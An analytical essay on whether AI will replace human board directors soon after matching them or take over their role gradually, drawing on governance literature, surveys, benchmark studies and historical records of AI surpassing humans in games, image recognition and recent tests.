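# Will AI overtake human board members soon after matching them, or take on their role by degrees?

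## The disagreement and what a board director does

A board of directors oversees a company or charity. Each director has a vote and owes legal duties to the organisation. The chief executive, who runs the organisation from day to day with a team of managers, reports to the board. Some directors have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare for meetings and test their arguments, and a few organisations have given an AI system a seat on the board. Some observers expect AI to replace human directors almost as soon as it equals them, while others expect a long period in which people and AI share the work.

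### The overtaking view and the gradual view

One view, which can be called the overtaking view, is that AI is of little use to a board until it matches the directors, and that it makes them redundant within months of that point. The argument is that a board makes a small number of hard decisions, and on these, advice worse than the directors' own judgment is a distraction, because somebody has to check it and checking takes as much skill as doing the work. But there is no reason to expect AI to stop improving once it matches the directors. Developers who have built a system as good as a good director will have a better one a few months later, and from then on a human vote can only make the decision worse. The period when people and AI could usefully work together is therefore too short to plan for.

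On the gradual view, AI is useful well before parity (the point at which it meets a stated human standard at a stated job), and its role grows by degrees. Even if nobody would trust a system's judgement on a merger, it can still read several hundred pages overnight and find an assumption that has changed since last quarter. If AI stays far above directors at some parts of the job and below them at others, there may be no single day when it matches them. Boards would then widen its role task by task, as they learn where it is reliable.

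Some people already expect AI to overtake humans in forecasting. They think AI forecasts will be worthless until they beat human ones, and that human forecasters will be pointless afterwards. Monday 8AM's newsletter article *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) discusses whether AI will make boards obsolete and calls the idea extreme, though not absurd.

Sam Altman, head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, has come closer to the overtaking view, but he was talking about chief executives. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that it would be to his shame if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. When Cowen suggested that AI might run parts of the company, Altman said he meant all of it. He said an AI would clearly do his job much better than he does "someday", and that a sizeable division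 run 85 percent by AI was a small single-digit number of years away. His position still differs from the overtaking view, because he gave no interval between an AI that equals him and one that surpasses him, and he saw AI as useful in the meantime, citing scientists who already found GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, a useful collaborator.

Some supporters of the gradual view talk about boards directly. Paul Smith founded Future Directors, a business that advises boards and sells them software. In Thriving on Overload's *Paul Smith on the future of boards, collective decision-making, deep democracy* (2024), he assumed that boards would stay human for the next 20 to 30 years, but urged them to start using generative AI now as "another voice in the room". For instance, if directors agree too easily, they can ask the system for reasons against the decision. INSEAD Knowledge's *A Revolution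 in Governance* argues more confidently that fears of AI making directors redundant are misplaced, and that AI will help them to see further and act faster.

These are weak grounds for a forecast. Smith introduced his figure of 20 to 30 years with "let's assume" and gave no argument for it. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, advertises the school's course on AI for directors at the end of the article, and Altman sells AI. Their statements show that informed people have different expectations, but do little to settle who is right.

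### What directors do

In the standard account, given in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025), management runs the corporation and the board oversees management to make sure it acts in shareholders' interest. In practice, the board's work consists mainly of exercising a few powers and bearing one liability.

The board appoints and can remove the chief executive. Smith described a board that could not decide whether to dismiss its chief executive for poor performance. The directors had split into a majority and a minority, with some supporting the incumbent and others wanting a replacement. Smith had every director argue both for and against the dismissal, with equal time for each, until nobody had anything left to add. He wanted enough support for the result that the losing side would go along with it, even if the board was not unanimous. An AI system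 might have given that board a better assessment of its chief executive, but it is less clear that this would have ended the deadlock.

OpenAI's board had the formal power to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in 2023, but he was back a few days later. INSEAD Knowledge attributes this partly to the board's failure to notice how far the company had moved from its non-profit beginnings towards commerce.

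A board also approves strategy and large transactions. Monday 8AM recommends that the full board decide on material investments, changes to the business model and the main choices about how much risk to accept, while committees handle vendor reviews and compliance, and management makes routine operating decisions. Between these decisions, the board monitors the company. It reads reports, questions managers, sets executive pay, reviews the accounts and sometimes hires an outside consultant or auditor for a second opinion.

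Finally, directors are legally accountable for what they do. Their fiduciary duty requires them to act with care and loyalty in the organisation's interest, but not to be right. As Larcker and colleagues describe it, a board that deliberates properly and has no conflict of interest has met its duty to shareholders, and it may rely on what management tells it unless it sees a red flag, in which case it must inquire. Directors may delegate work to committees, advisers or executives, but, as Smith pointed out, they keep the legal responsibility. AI complicates this however capable it is, because a director who runs a private AI analysis of the company may find a red flag that was not in the management papers, and so acquire a duty to pursue it. Larcker and colleagues consider it unknown how this will affect what the law expects of directors.

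Shareholders can vote out a company's board, but at many charities only the other board members can remove a director. Cold Takes' *Nonprofit Boards Are Weird* describes the result as great power combined with low engagement and almost no accountability. Effective Altruism Germany, a membership association, is an exception. Its co-director, Patrick Gruban, says in *Patrick Gruban on Effective Altruism Germany* that the members elect its six-person board and can replace it. If a charity board that answers to no one delegates its judgement to an AI, no outside body has an obvious way to undo that.

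### Part-time directors and management's papers

Most directors have another occupation. The majority are non-executive, meaning the organisation does not employ them, and Smith said boards usually meet once a month or once a quarter. Charity directors may give even less time. Gruban's board members are unpaid, and he thought about two hours a month was enough while things went well, to cover a call every other month or so and a yearly review of the management and the finances. In a crisis he would expect 10 to 20 hours, mostly from the few members who take the lead.

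Directors have too little time to find out for themselves what is going on in a large organisation. They depend on papers that management writes, which usually reach them through the chief executive, whose performance they are supposed to judge. According to INSEAD Knowledge, executives can select information that shows success and leave out failure, they write for readers as expert as themselves, and the papers often arrive just before the meeting. Directors then spend the meeting on short-term matters such as validating the financial results and seldom get to long-term strategy.

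Economists call this an information asymmetry, and Larcker and colleagues think it can be severe. They point to a 2004 study by the accounting firm Deloitte, which found that the figures directors received did not match what they considered the important drivers of their companies' performance. Larcker and colleagues add that repeated corporate collapses have shown how many boards knew very little about the risks their managers were running.

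The best argument for the gradual view comes from the gap between board and management. If directors often go wrong because they have not seen the relevant figure, or have not had an evening to think about it, then a system with mediocre judgement can help them today, because it can keep working on a question for as long as needed. The overtaking view overlooks this kind of help because it treats a director as a source of judgement, and so assumes that an adviser with worse judgement has nothing to offer.

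How much AI will help directors is uncertain. Larcker and colleagues expect it to narrow the information gap by letting directors search and combine information that management did not give them. But they also expect managers to rehearse their presentations with AI, asking it where their argument is weakest, before the board sees them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026), a theoretical paper on chief executives and their boards, also starts from the possibility that executives' use of AI will disrupt the flow of information to directors. According to Larcker and colleagues, companies that have greatly increased what they share with directors report that preparation takes longer because everyone expects more of it. A director with two hours a month may not have time to use what AI finds.

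The same gap also limits a very capable system. An AI that reads only the board papers has only the information management chose to include, however well it reasons. To do better, it needs access to the company's records. Larcker and colleagues note that such access would in theory put almost no limit on what directors could learn, and that boards might not want it for legal reasons. They also ask at what point directors with that much information become managers. Better models will not settle that question, and someone still has to decide what the system may see.

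### Ability and authority

Ability is how well an AI system does a director's work, and authority is how far the organisation lets the system's output determine its decisions. A tool that one director consults in private has almost no authority. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* reports that Aiden, an AI system, takes part in board meetings without a vote and that the minutes record its contributions. Because of that record, Aiden has slightly more authority than the private tool. A system with a vote has more still, and one that decides alone has full authority.

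AI may be able to run a company before people are willing to let it. Altman expected AI to be "pretty good pretty soon" at making most of a company's decisions, but he thought that society and the company's own staff might take much longer to become comfortable with it. He said that people trust other people more than they trust AI, even where that is irrational, and will want a human doctor even when the AI doctor is better. OpenAI itself was a small example. When Cowen asked how far the company was from replacing internal email and office chat with AI agents that sort most things out among themselves, Altman said it was very far. He suspected that this was because nobody had tried and people get stuck in their ways, rather than because of the models.

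An AI can also be given authority before it matches human directors. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's national wealth fund made an AI system called SKAI a voting director, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, but the appointment doesn't show that SKAI does the job as well as the human directors. Authority can shift without a formal decision, too. In an article from NTU (2026), a university in Singapore, associate professor Angie Low imagines a director who opposes the chief executive's proposal while the board's AI supports it, based on its data models. She suspects that the other directors will trust the AI more as it gets better, and finds this a little worrying. The human director would still have a vote but would have less influence.

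Altman predicts that boards will delay giving AI authority, but doesn't argue that they should. Monday 8AM argues that they should, because boards owe shareholders accountability and a machine cannot take over the responsibility for a choice. If that is right, it remains so however well AI performs. But someone who would keep human directors only because they judge better than AI would have to change their mind once that was no longer true.

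Since ability and authority can each move quickly or slowly, there are four combinations.

| | Authority passes quickly | Authority passes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability rises quickly** | The overtaking view: AI passes directors within months of matching them, and boards no longer need them | AI soon decides better than directors, but organisations keep human boards for years; Altman expects something like this for chief executives |
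| **Ability rises slowly** | Boards give AI a vote, or defer to it, before it can do the job; SKAI may be a case | The gradual view: AI improves unevenly, and boards widen its role as it proves reliable |

The view that AI will overtake human directors soon after matching them requires both rapid improvement in AI and a rapid handover of the directors' role. Evidence that AI improves very fast supports only the first. To conclude that directors would become redundant, one also has to show that shareholders, courts and the directors themselves would hand over the role within months, or that they should.

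The gradual view depends less on how fast AI improves. Its claim that AI is useful before it matches human directors does not depend on how long that takes, and a board could insist on handing over authority in steps even if AI's ability rose sharply. The board would then make some decisions less well than the AI would have. If a board hands over authority too early, its directors are legally responsible for the decisions of a system that was not yet fit to make them.

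## What it would mean for AI to match a human director

The claim that AI will make directors redundant within months of matching them is unclear until we specify which directors it must match, and at which tasks. An AI might analyse accounts better than the average director several years before it does so better than the best one, and still be unable to do other parts of the job. AI will therefore seem to overtake directors slowly if we start counting when it matches the average director, but by the time it can do the whole job, it may already be far better than them at most of it.

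### Which directors AI has to match

The average director is the easiest standard to meet, and it may be quite low. PwC's *A growing call for accountability in the boardroom* (2026) reports a survey of more than 600 directors of US public companies, in which 55 percent said their board should replace at least one member and 41 percent said a colleague did not contribute meaningfully to discussions. But these are opinions about colleagues, so they don't provide a measure of performance to compare an AI against.

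The law doesn't provide a score either, because it requires directors to take care but doesn't require them to be right. Section 174 of the UK Companies Act (*A company's directors*, 2006) requires the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person who has the knowledge expected of someone in the role, plus any other knowledge the director has. A director who is also an accountant must therefore meet a higher standard.

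Matching the best director is a harder standard, and how hard depends on how the best is chosen. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI designs and interprets research experiments, compares the AI with the best human attempt at each task. At least two experts try every task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject. If two experts and an AI are all equally good, the AI will come first only about a third of the time, so it will seem to fall short of human level. With more experts, the standard rises further. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with people, note that the uncertainty in a sample's top score is hard to estimate, so their most demanding profile uses the 99th percentile instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could speed up research, adopts a definition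 of general AI that requires it to beat 90 percent of skilled adults.

A percentile depends on who is in the sample. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring everyone against the world's population. On its scale, a question's level is −log(p), where p is the share of people who would answer it correctly. If the logarithm has base 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question and one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question. This would make claims about human level comparable across tests, but it would not be much help in comparing AI with directors. Most people have never read a set of company accounts, so an AI could read them better than 99 percent of humanity and still be worse at it than an ordinary director.

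A whole board deliberating is usually harder to match than any one of its members, but not always. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player, beat "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves for the world's side, and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. But the chess players all saw the same position, whereas directors know different things about their company and so have more to gain from pooling their knowledge. A board's quality is also hard to judge. In a separate PwC survey, 41 percent of executives rated their board excellent or good, and the high ratings came mostly from the executives closest to the board.

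Comparing one AI with a whole board may be unfair, since a company that can run one copy of a system can run twelve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise defines parity in research as the point where AI systems together can do almost all the mental work of human researchers. But if twelve copies of one system all make the same mistakes, they are not much like twelve directors.

### A standard that rises with AI

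The fourth candidate is a director who already uses AI, as many now do. Diligent, which sells software to boards, surveyed 104 directors of US public companies and found that 82 percent had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66 percent in September 2025. NHH's *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, a university survey from early 2026, found that three in four Norwegian board members use AI. These figures show that directors use AI, but not that it makes them better. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) is less clear even on use, since most of its respondents didn't know whether their directors used such tools.

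If AI helps a director, a better AI will usually help more, which raises the standard that AI has to match. For yes-or-no decisions, the number that the director and the AI get right together equals the number the AI would get right alone, plus the AI's errors that the director corrects, minus the AI's right answers that the director overrules.

Suppose a director working alone gets 60 decisions in 100 right, and this year's AI gets 64. The AI has overtaken the unaided director. But if the director corrects ten of the AI's errors and spoils four of its right answers, together they get 70, and the AI alone is still behind the pair. Now suppose a later AI gets 80 right, and the director corrects three of its errors and spoils four of its right answers. Together they get 79, so the company would do better to use the AI alone.

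The overtaking view needs this last comparison because it concludes that a human vote can only make the decision worse, and an AI that beats an unaided director doesn't establish that. Better AI makes fewer errors for the director to correct, but the director may also learn to overrule it less often, and so could remain useful well after the AI has passed every unaided human. *TasteVal* falls between the unaided and aided standards. Its human experts all had the same AI write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Allowing them that help would set a different, probably higher, human standard for the same test.

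### Tasks, averages and outcomes

Even with the standard fixed, an AI can match directors at a task, such as finding the weak assumption in a budget, without matching them in the job. The job also includes deciding which questions to ask, persuading colleagues, and taking responsibility for a vote. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, explains that directors may take advice but must use their own judgement on whether to act on it. A director who passed on an AI's conclusions unexamined would therefore be leaving out part of the job, even if every conclusion was correct. Burnell and colleagues write that however well a system does on tests of reasoning or memory, anyone who wants to use it for a particular job still has to try it out on that job's work. If an AI matches directors at different duties in different years, it may not match them in the job until the last of those years.

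An AI may also match directors on average while its worst decisions are much worse than theirs. Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can give wildly different results on repeated attempts at the same task, especially if the task has many steps. A researcher can average over the attempts, but a board usually makes a given decision once. The board would want to know how often the AI fails and how bad its worst answers are, as well as how good the typical one is.

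Any comparison also has to distinguish good advice from good outcomes. A board may ignore the AI's advice, or follow it and have management carry it out badly, or just be unlucky. Luck is a serious problem because boards make few large decisions. Suppose a director is right on 60 percent of them and an AI on 70 percent. It would take about 350 decisions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A board that makes ten a year would need 35 years. That is too long to wait, so the board will have to judge the AI mainly on its reasoning, or on smaller questions that are answered sooner.

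### Three hard cases

An AI could analyse board papers better than any director and still fall short of one if people told it nothing in confidence. If the finance director tells the chair privately that she no longer trusts the sales forecasts, the AI still has only the forecasts, and even an excellent analysis will rest on the wrong numbers. Directors already give AI sensitive documents (in Diligent's survey, roughly 30 percent had used it to summarise board papers or meeting materials), but much of what a chair knows was never in a document.

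This AI has overtaken directors at the task but has not matched them in the job, because it never hears what people say in private. It might match them within a month if executives decided to confide in it, even with no improvement in the model, and it might never match them if executives didn't. A board therefore couldn't use the speed of AI progress to predict how long it would have to wait.

An AI could be right more often than a human director and still be the worse decision-maker, if its rare errors were ruinous. Suppose that over 100 decisions a director makes 20 mistakes, each costing £1 million, for a total of £20 million. The AI makes only five mistakes, but four cost £1 million each and one costs £100 million, for a total of £104 million. If its largest mistake had cost £10 million instead, its total would have been £14 million and it would have been the better decision-maker.

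Adding up costs understates the danger when a mistake can bankrupt the company, because a bankrupt company can't earn the money back on later decisions. If every decision carries a 1 percent chance of ruin and the board makes ten a year, the company has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving for ten years. A trial would not easily detect this risk, because an AI that made no ruinous error in 100 trial decisions could still have about a 3 percent chance of ruin on each decision.

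Human directors ruin companies too, so a fair comparison has to count their disasters. It also matters whether directors can see the AI's disasters coming. If the AI's worst errors are obvious to a person, a director who checks its work and vetoes only those errors is worth keeping, even if the AI judges everything else much better than he does. If its worst errors are hard to tell from its good ideas, checking won't help much.

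An AI that is right as often as a human director can still make a board worse if its mistakes match another director's. On a board of three directors who are each right 70 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 78 percent of the time, because two directors are seldom wrong together. If an AI that is also right 70 percent of the time replaces one of them, and its mistakes are independent too, the board is right just as often as before. But if the AI is wrong exactly when one of the remaining directors is, those two always vote together and outvote the third, so the board is right only 70 percent of the time.

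This AI matches the individual director but makes the board as a whole worse. It also shows that one can't define overtaking only by whether a person still adds anything. The director whose errors the AI copies adds nothing to it, although it is no better than he is. To have overtaken him, the AI must also be right more often than he is.

It is uncertain how closely AI errors follow human ones. Romero and colleagues think there is enough evidence that people and AI tend to go wrong on the same questions, provided one has a good measure of difficulty. They cite work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where AI fails more often as the problems get harder. Failing on the same questions is a weaker similarity than giving the same wrong answers, since two students may both miss the last question on an exam but write down different answers. A board, though, often faces a yes-or-no choice,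 where a person and an AI that are both wrong must give the same answer.

### Strange intelligence

In each of these cases, the AI is better than directors in one respect and worse, or no help, in another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect this to be normal for AI. Building on Susan Schneider's work, they argue against what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. On that model, AI starts below humans, catches up, and then passes them.

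They have two main objections. One is that "human level" is a poor benchmark. It shifts, as when people stopped regarding chess as a summit of intellect once machines mastered it. It is also vague, because nobody knows how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. One could list every kind of task, weight each one and calculate a total, but somebody else could choose equally sensible weights and get a very different total. And it is arguably unprincipled to measure intelligence in general by human strengths, when apes are intelligent too.

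Their other, deeper objection starts from their definition of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to count or weigh them. If abilities are only weakly correlated, a single number leaves out most of what there is to know about them. They call a being's intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks as people do, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. AI has a different architecture from a brain and no evolutionary history, so they expect it to combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes in the same field. A system could therefore make a bizarre mistake without being stupid, or score highly on an IQ test without being broadly capable.

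If they are right, AI may never pass through a stage of being roughly like a human director, and there would be no date from which to count "months after parity". I don't think this fully applies to boards, because a director has a job description, which intelligence in general lacks, and a particular company can say which duties matter most to it. That would still be a judgement, and another company might weigh the duties differently and reach parity in a different year.

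### When a single scale still predicts

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper objection depends on abilities being only weakly correlated, but among AI models so far, they are strongly correlated. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model one number for its capability, C, and each test one number for its difficulty, D. The predicted score depends on C − D through an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets 50 percent, and the score climbs towards 100 percent as capability rises further above difficulty. On tests with more than 40 scores, the curve accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. C also predicted how long a task each model could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Ho and colleagues say that capability is not really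 a single number, and they found exceptions, such as Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked at tests closer to paid work. The study used scores from 96 configurations of AI models on twelve tests, four of which imitate professional work or the use of software tools over several steps. Zhu predicted each of those four scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 percent of the differences between models. Three separate ability scores accounted for slightly more, 81 percent, but that advantage disappeared under some statistical methods. Newer models also tended to be better in all areas, as one would expect if abilities rise together.

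This pattern may not last. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single score could capture 92 percent of the variation on four tests among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise models in reasoning. But the later figure rests on only four models, and Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still has one dominant dimension. A more serious concern is that the tests may be too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also finds that one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and ten tests, and treats this partly as a sign that many tests measure the same thing.

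A single scale is thus a reasonable way to forecast how quickly AI will improve at work that resembles the tests. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will match directors, because all these studies compare AI models with one another. Two abilities can improve together in every new model and still reach the human level years apart, if people are much better at one than the other. Testing for this would require giving directors and AI the same tests and comparing their results ability by ability. Burnell and colleagues propose doing this for people in general, with separate scores for ten abilities instead of a total. They report large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking. A director uses social cognition to judge whether a chief executive is hiding something, and metacognition to judge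 whether she knows enough to vote.

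## How fast AI has crossed the human range in other tasks

Measuring how long AI takes to get from an ordinary person's level to the best person's requires scores for both people and machines on the same task over many years, not just comparisons between AI models. Such records exist mostly for games and a few kinds of image. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, has compiled several, and in most of them AI took decades to cross that range. But on two difficult tests from 2025, AI went from failing almost everything to getting almost everything right in 16 months or less.

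### Board games, a video game and a quiz show

Chess has the best records. Players have Elo ratings, and one rated 200 points above an opponent should take about three-quarters of the points. Beginners have ratings of about 800. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program at beginner level to 1957, though without a reliable source for its rating. The first program rated above every human came in 2006, about 49 years later, when Rybka had a rating of 2,902 and the top human, Garry Kasparov, had 2,851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts uses ratings because the weaker player sometimes wins a match. Human and program ratings are only roughly comparable, because programs earn theirs mainly against other programs.

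The crossing takes much less time when measured from a stronger player. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tracks the best program of each year on the ordinary hardware of its time. In 1984 that program was rated 1,631, slightly better than an average player. The leading program had passed the best humans by 2005, 21 years later, after gaining about 58 points a year. At that rate, a program would need about 11 years to get from 2,200, roughly professional level, to Kasparov's 2,851. It would pass Kasparov within six months of matching another player only if that player was rated within about 30 points of him.

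In draughts, a program could beat novices by about 1956. In 1994, Chinook took the world title from Marion Tinsley, who had cancer and withdrew after six drawn games. Chinook did not beat him in that match, so programs took about 38 years to go from novice level to roughly the champion's level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) takes most of its dates from Wikipedia and describes them as somewhat unreliable.

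AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. A match that short is weak evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player, but by October a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten him.

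StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, came out in 1998. Korzekwa (2020), also of AI Impacts, thinks programmers could have written a bot that beat new players as soon as the game was released. Twenty years after the release, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship series. How AlphaStar compares with human players depends on whether the rules let it give commands faster than human hands can.

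The quiz show Jeopardy! is the only one of these games in which AI crossed the human range quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* estimates that AI took two or three years to go from the level of the show's weaker champions to beating Ken Jennings, its most famous one, in 2011. But the weaker champions were already very good. AI Impacts guesses that the gap between beginners and weaker champions is at least four times the gap between weaker champions and the best, so the whole crossing would take a decade or more.

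### Photographs and eye scans

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and programs in its yearly contest had five guesses at what each picture showed. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases its ordinary human level on five people, the researchers and some of their friends, whose median score was 81 percent. A program first beat that in 2012, with 84.7 percent. In 2015 another reached 95.5 percent, just above the 94.9 percent of a person who had practised on several hundred pictures. The crossing took three years, but both human standards are weak. The lower one comes from only five people, and the best possible human score is unknown because nobody labels photographs competitively.

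Later work also casts doubt on whether AI had passed people at recognising things. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* reports that people still did better in practical use than models with high test scores. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a study that accepted several labels per picture and scored living things separately from objects. On that basis, the median person was right 99 percent of the time and the best model 95 percent. People had lost many of their points on fine distinctions, such as dog breeds, that few of them had learned.

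A crossing can be hard to date when success has two measures, as it does in detecting the eye disease diabetic retinopathy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes detected, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes cleared. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson finds that eye specialists averaged 82 percent on sensitivity and 95 percent on specificity. A 1996 program scored 88.4 and 83.5 percent, so it already detected more disease than the specialists but raised more false alarms. In 2016 a Google algorithm scored 97.5 and 93.4 percent, on a par with eight specialists. Johnson estimates that the crossing took about ten years, although these two results are twenty years apart.

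Both ends of that range are expert levels. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found the same problem in other tasks, where researchers have compared some programs only with experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed ordinary people. One algorithm's success also didn't mean that others would do as well. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a trial of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 percent, and most did no better than human graders.

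### Two tests from 2025

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Human test-takers averaged 60 percent, and each puzzle was solved by at least two people. The best AI score was 3.0 percent in May 2025. It reached 72.9 percent and then 84.6 percent in February 2026, and OpenAI reported a score of 95.0 percent in September 2026.

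AI therefore passed the average test-taker at some point in the nine months before the February scores. Measured against every puzzle that people have solved, AI still fell short in September, at least seven months after passing the average. But those solutions came from many people, and the best individual may have solved far fewer puzzles. If the best person would have scored 80 percent, AI passed both the average and the best within those nine months. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to the view that AI will overtake board members soon after matching them.

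Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, it had 50 research-level problems and the best AI score was about 5 percent. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and Epoch declared the level saturated.

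In between, Epoch corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original 50 problems were faulty and no AI could score on them, the best score on the sound ones would have been only about 9 percent. But these figures don't include a human score on the same problems, so they show how fast AI improved, not how long it took to go from the level of ordinary mathematicians to that of the best.

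| Task | Lower human standard | Upper human standard | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beats novices, about 1956 | Roughly level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Chess, from beginner | Rating of about 800, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Chess, from average player | Rating of 1,631, 1984 | Above the best humans, 2005 | 21 years |
| Go | Better than beginners, by 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
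| StarCraft | Beats a new player, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years, without clearly passing the best |
| Jeopardy! | Weaker champions, about 2008 or 2009 | Most famous champion, 2011 | 2 to 3 years |
| ImageNet photographs | Median of five untrained people, 2012 | One trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below the average specialist, 1996 | Level with eight specialists, 2016 | 20 years |
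| ARC-AGI-2 | Average test-taker (60 percent), by February 2026 | Every puzzle, not reached by September 2026 | At least 7 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | No human score | No human score | From 5 to 97.6 percent in 14 months |

### Why some crossings take decades

How long AI takes to cross the human range in a task depends on how much people's ability varies and how fast AI improves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that the human range is narrow. On a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees, he puts the village idiot right next to Einstein, so an AI that reached the village idiot's level would soon pass Einstein's. The reasoning is that human brains are nearly identical compared with all the other minds that could exist, so it should take little engineering to get from a mediocre one to an excellent one.

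AI Impacts replies that people with similar brains perform very differently. It cites the physicist William Shockley, who found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* adds that the median practitioner of a skill is often much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. But AI Impacts doesn't think these differences show how hard it is to build a better mind. Harmful mutations would make some people worse at thinking than others even if improving on the best brain were extremely difficult, just as breaking a random part can make a machine worse.

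Practice probably widens the range of human skill. Chess masters train for years and learn the result of every game, whereas hardly anyone has trained to label photographs. That may be why programs crossed the human range so much faster on ImageNet than in chess. Directors fall in between. They have long careers but seldom find out whether a particular decision was right, so the gap between the average director and the best may be smaller than in chess, and AI would then cross it faster. This is speculative, since nobody has measured directors on a common scale.

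The speed of improvement varies as well. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares old and new versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and attributes 30 to 50 percent of recent progress in computer chess to faster hardware and the rest to better algorithms. A new method can also bring a sudden improvement. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team in the ImageNet contest mislabelled at least a quarter of the pictures in 2010 and 2011, before AlexNet, a neural network, cut the error rate to about 16 percent. Even so, that advance equalled less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

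Most of the older programs could do only one thing. Improving Deep Blue's chess, for example, would not have helped with reading eye scans. Today the same general models are tested in many subjects, and improving one model can raise its scores in all of them. This is a good reason to expect AI to cross the human range faster in future tasks than it did in chess. AI Impacts also warns that past crossing times would be a poor guide if AI systems began to improve themselves.

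### How far the record applies to boards

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists only five tasks, and four of them are games. The list is also biased towards tasks where AI has already crossed the whole human range. Robots have long handled objects clumsily, and when AI Impacts considered this task, it knew of nobody who expected robots to match normal human ability soon. Such a task has no end date to record, so the average crossing time looks shorter than it is.

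New tests have a different bias. Their designers look for questions that current AI can't answer but may soon be able to, because a test on which every model scores zero doesn't help compare models. The record of a test therefore often begins shortly before scores rise sharply. If ARC-AGI-2 had existed in 2015, AI would probably have failed it for ten years before the jump. This bias mainly affects how long AI seems to take to reach the human range, and doesn't explain why AI then moved so quickly from the average test-taker's 60 percent to 84.6 percent.

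All these tasks also have clear scoring, and developers worked hard to make AI good at them. A system that learns Go can play millions of games against itself and learn who won each one. A company makes a particular acquisition only once, and may need years to learn whether it was wise. AI might still become good at such decisions by learning general skills from other tasks, but developers would have trouble training it directly on these decisions, or even noticing that it had surpassed the best directors.

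The record therefore doesn't support a general rule that AI passes the best people within months of matching ordinary ones, though this may already have happened on a test with clear answers. AI could plausibly improve that quickly at the parts of a director's work that most resemble such a test, like finding an inconsistency in a set of accounts. For the rest of the work, the record is much weaker evidence for either a fast or a slow crossing.

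### Human-machine teams in chess

Chess players have tested the overtaking view's claim that a person has nothing to add once AI is better. In 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults a program during the game. Freestyle tournaments later allowed any combination of people and programs, and players called a team of both a centaur. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that centaurs consistently took first place in eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although programs alone were already better than any human.

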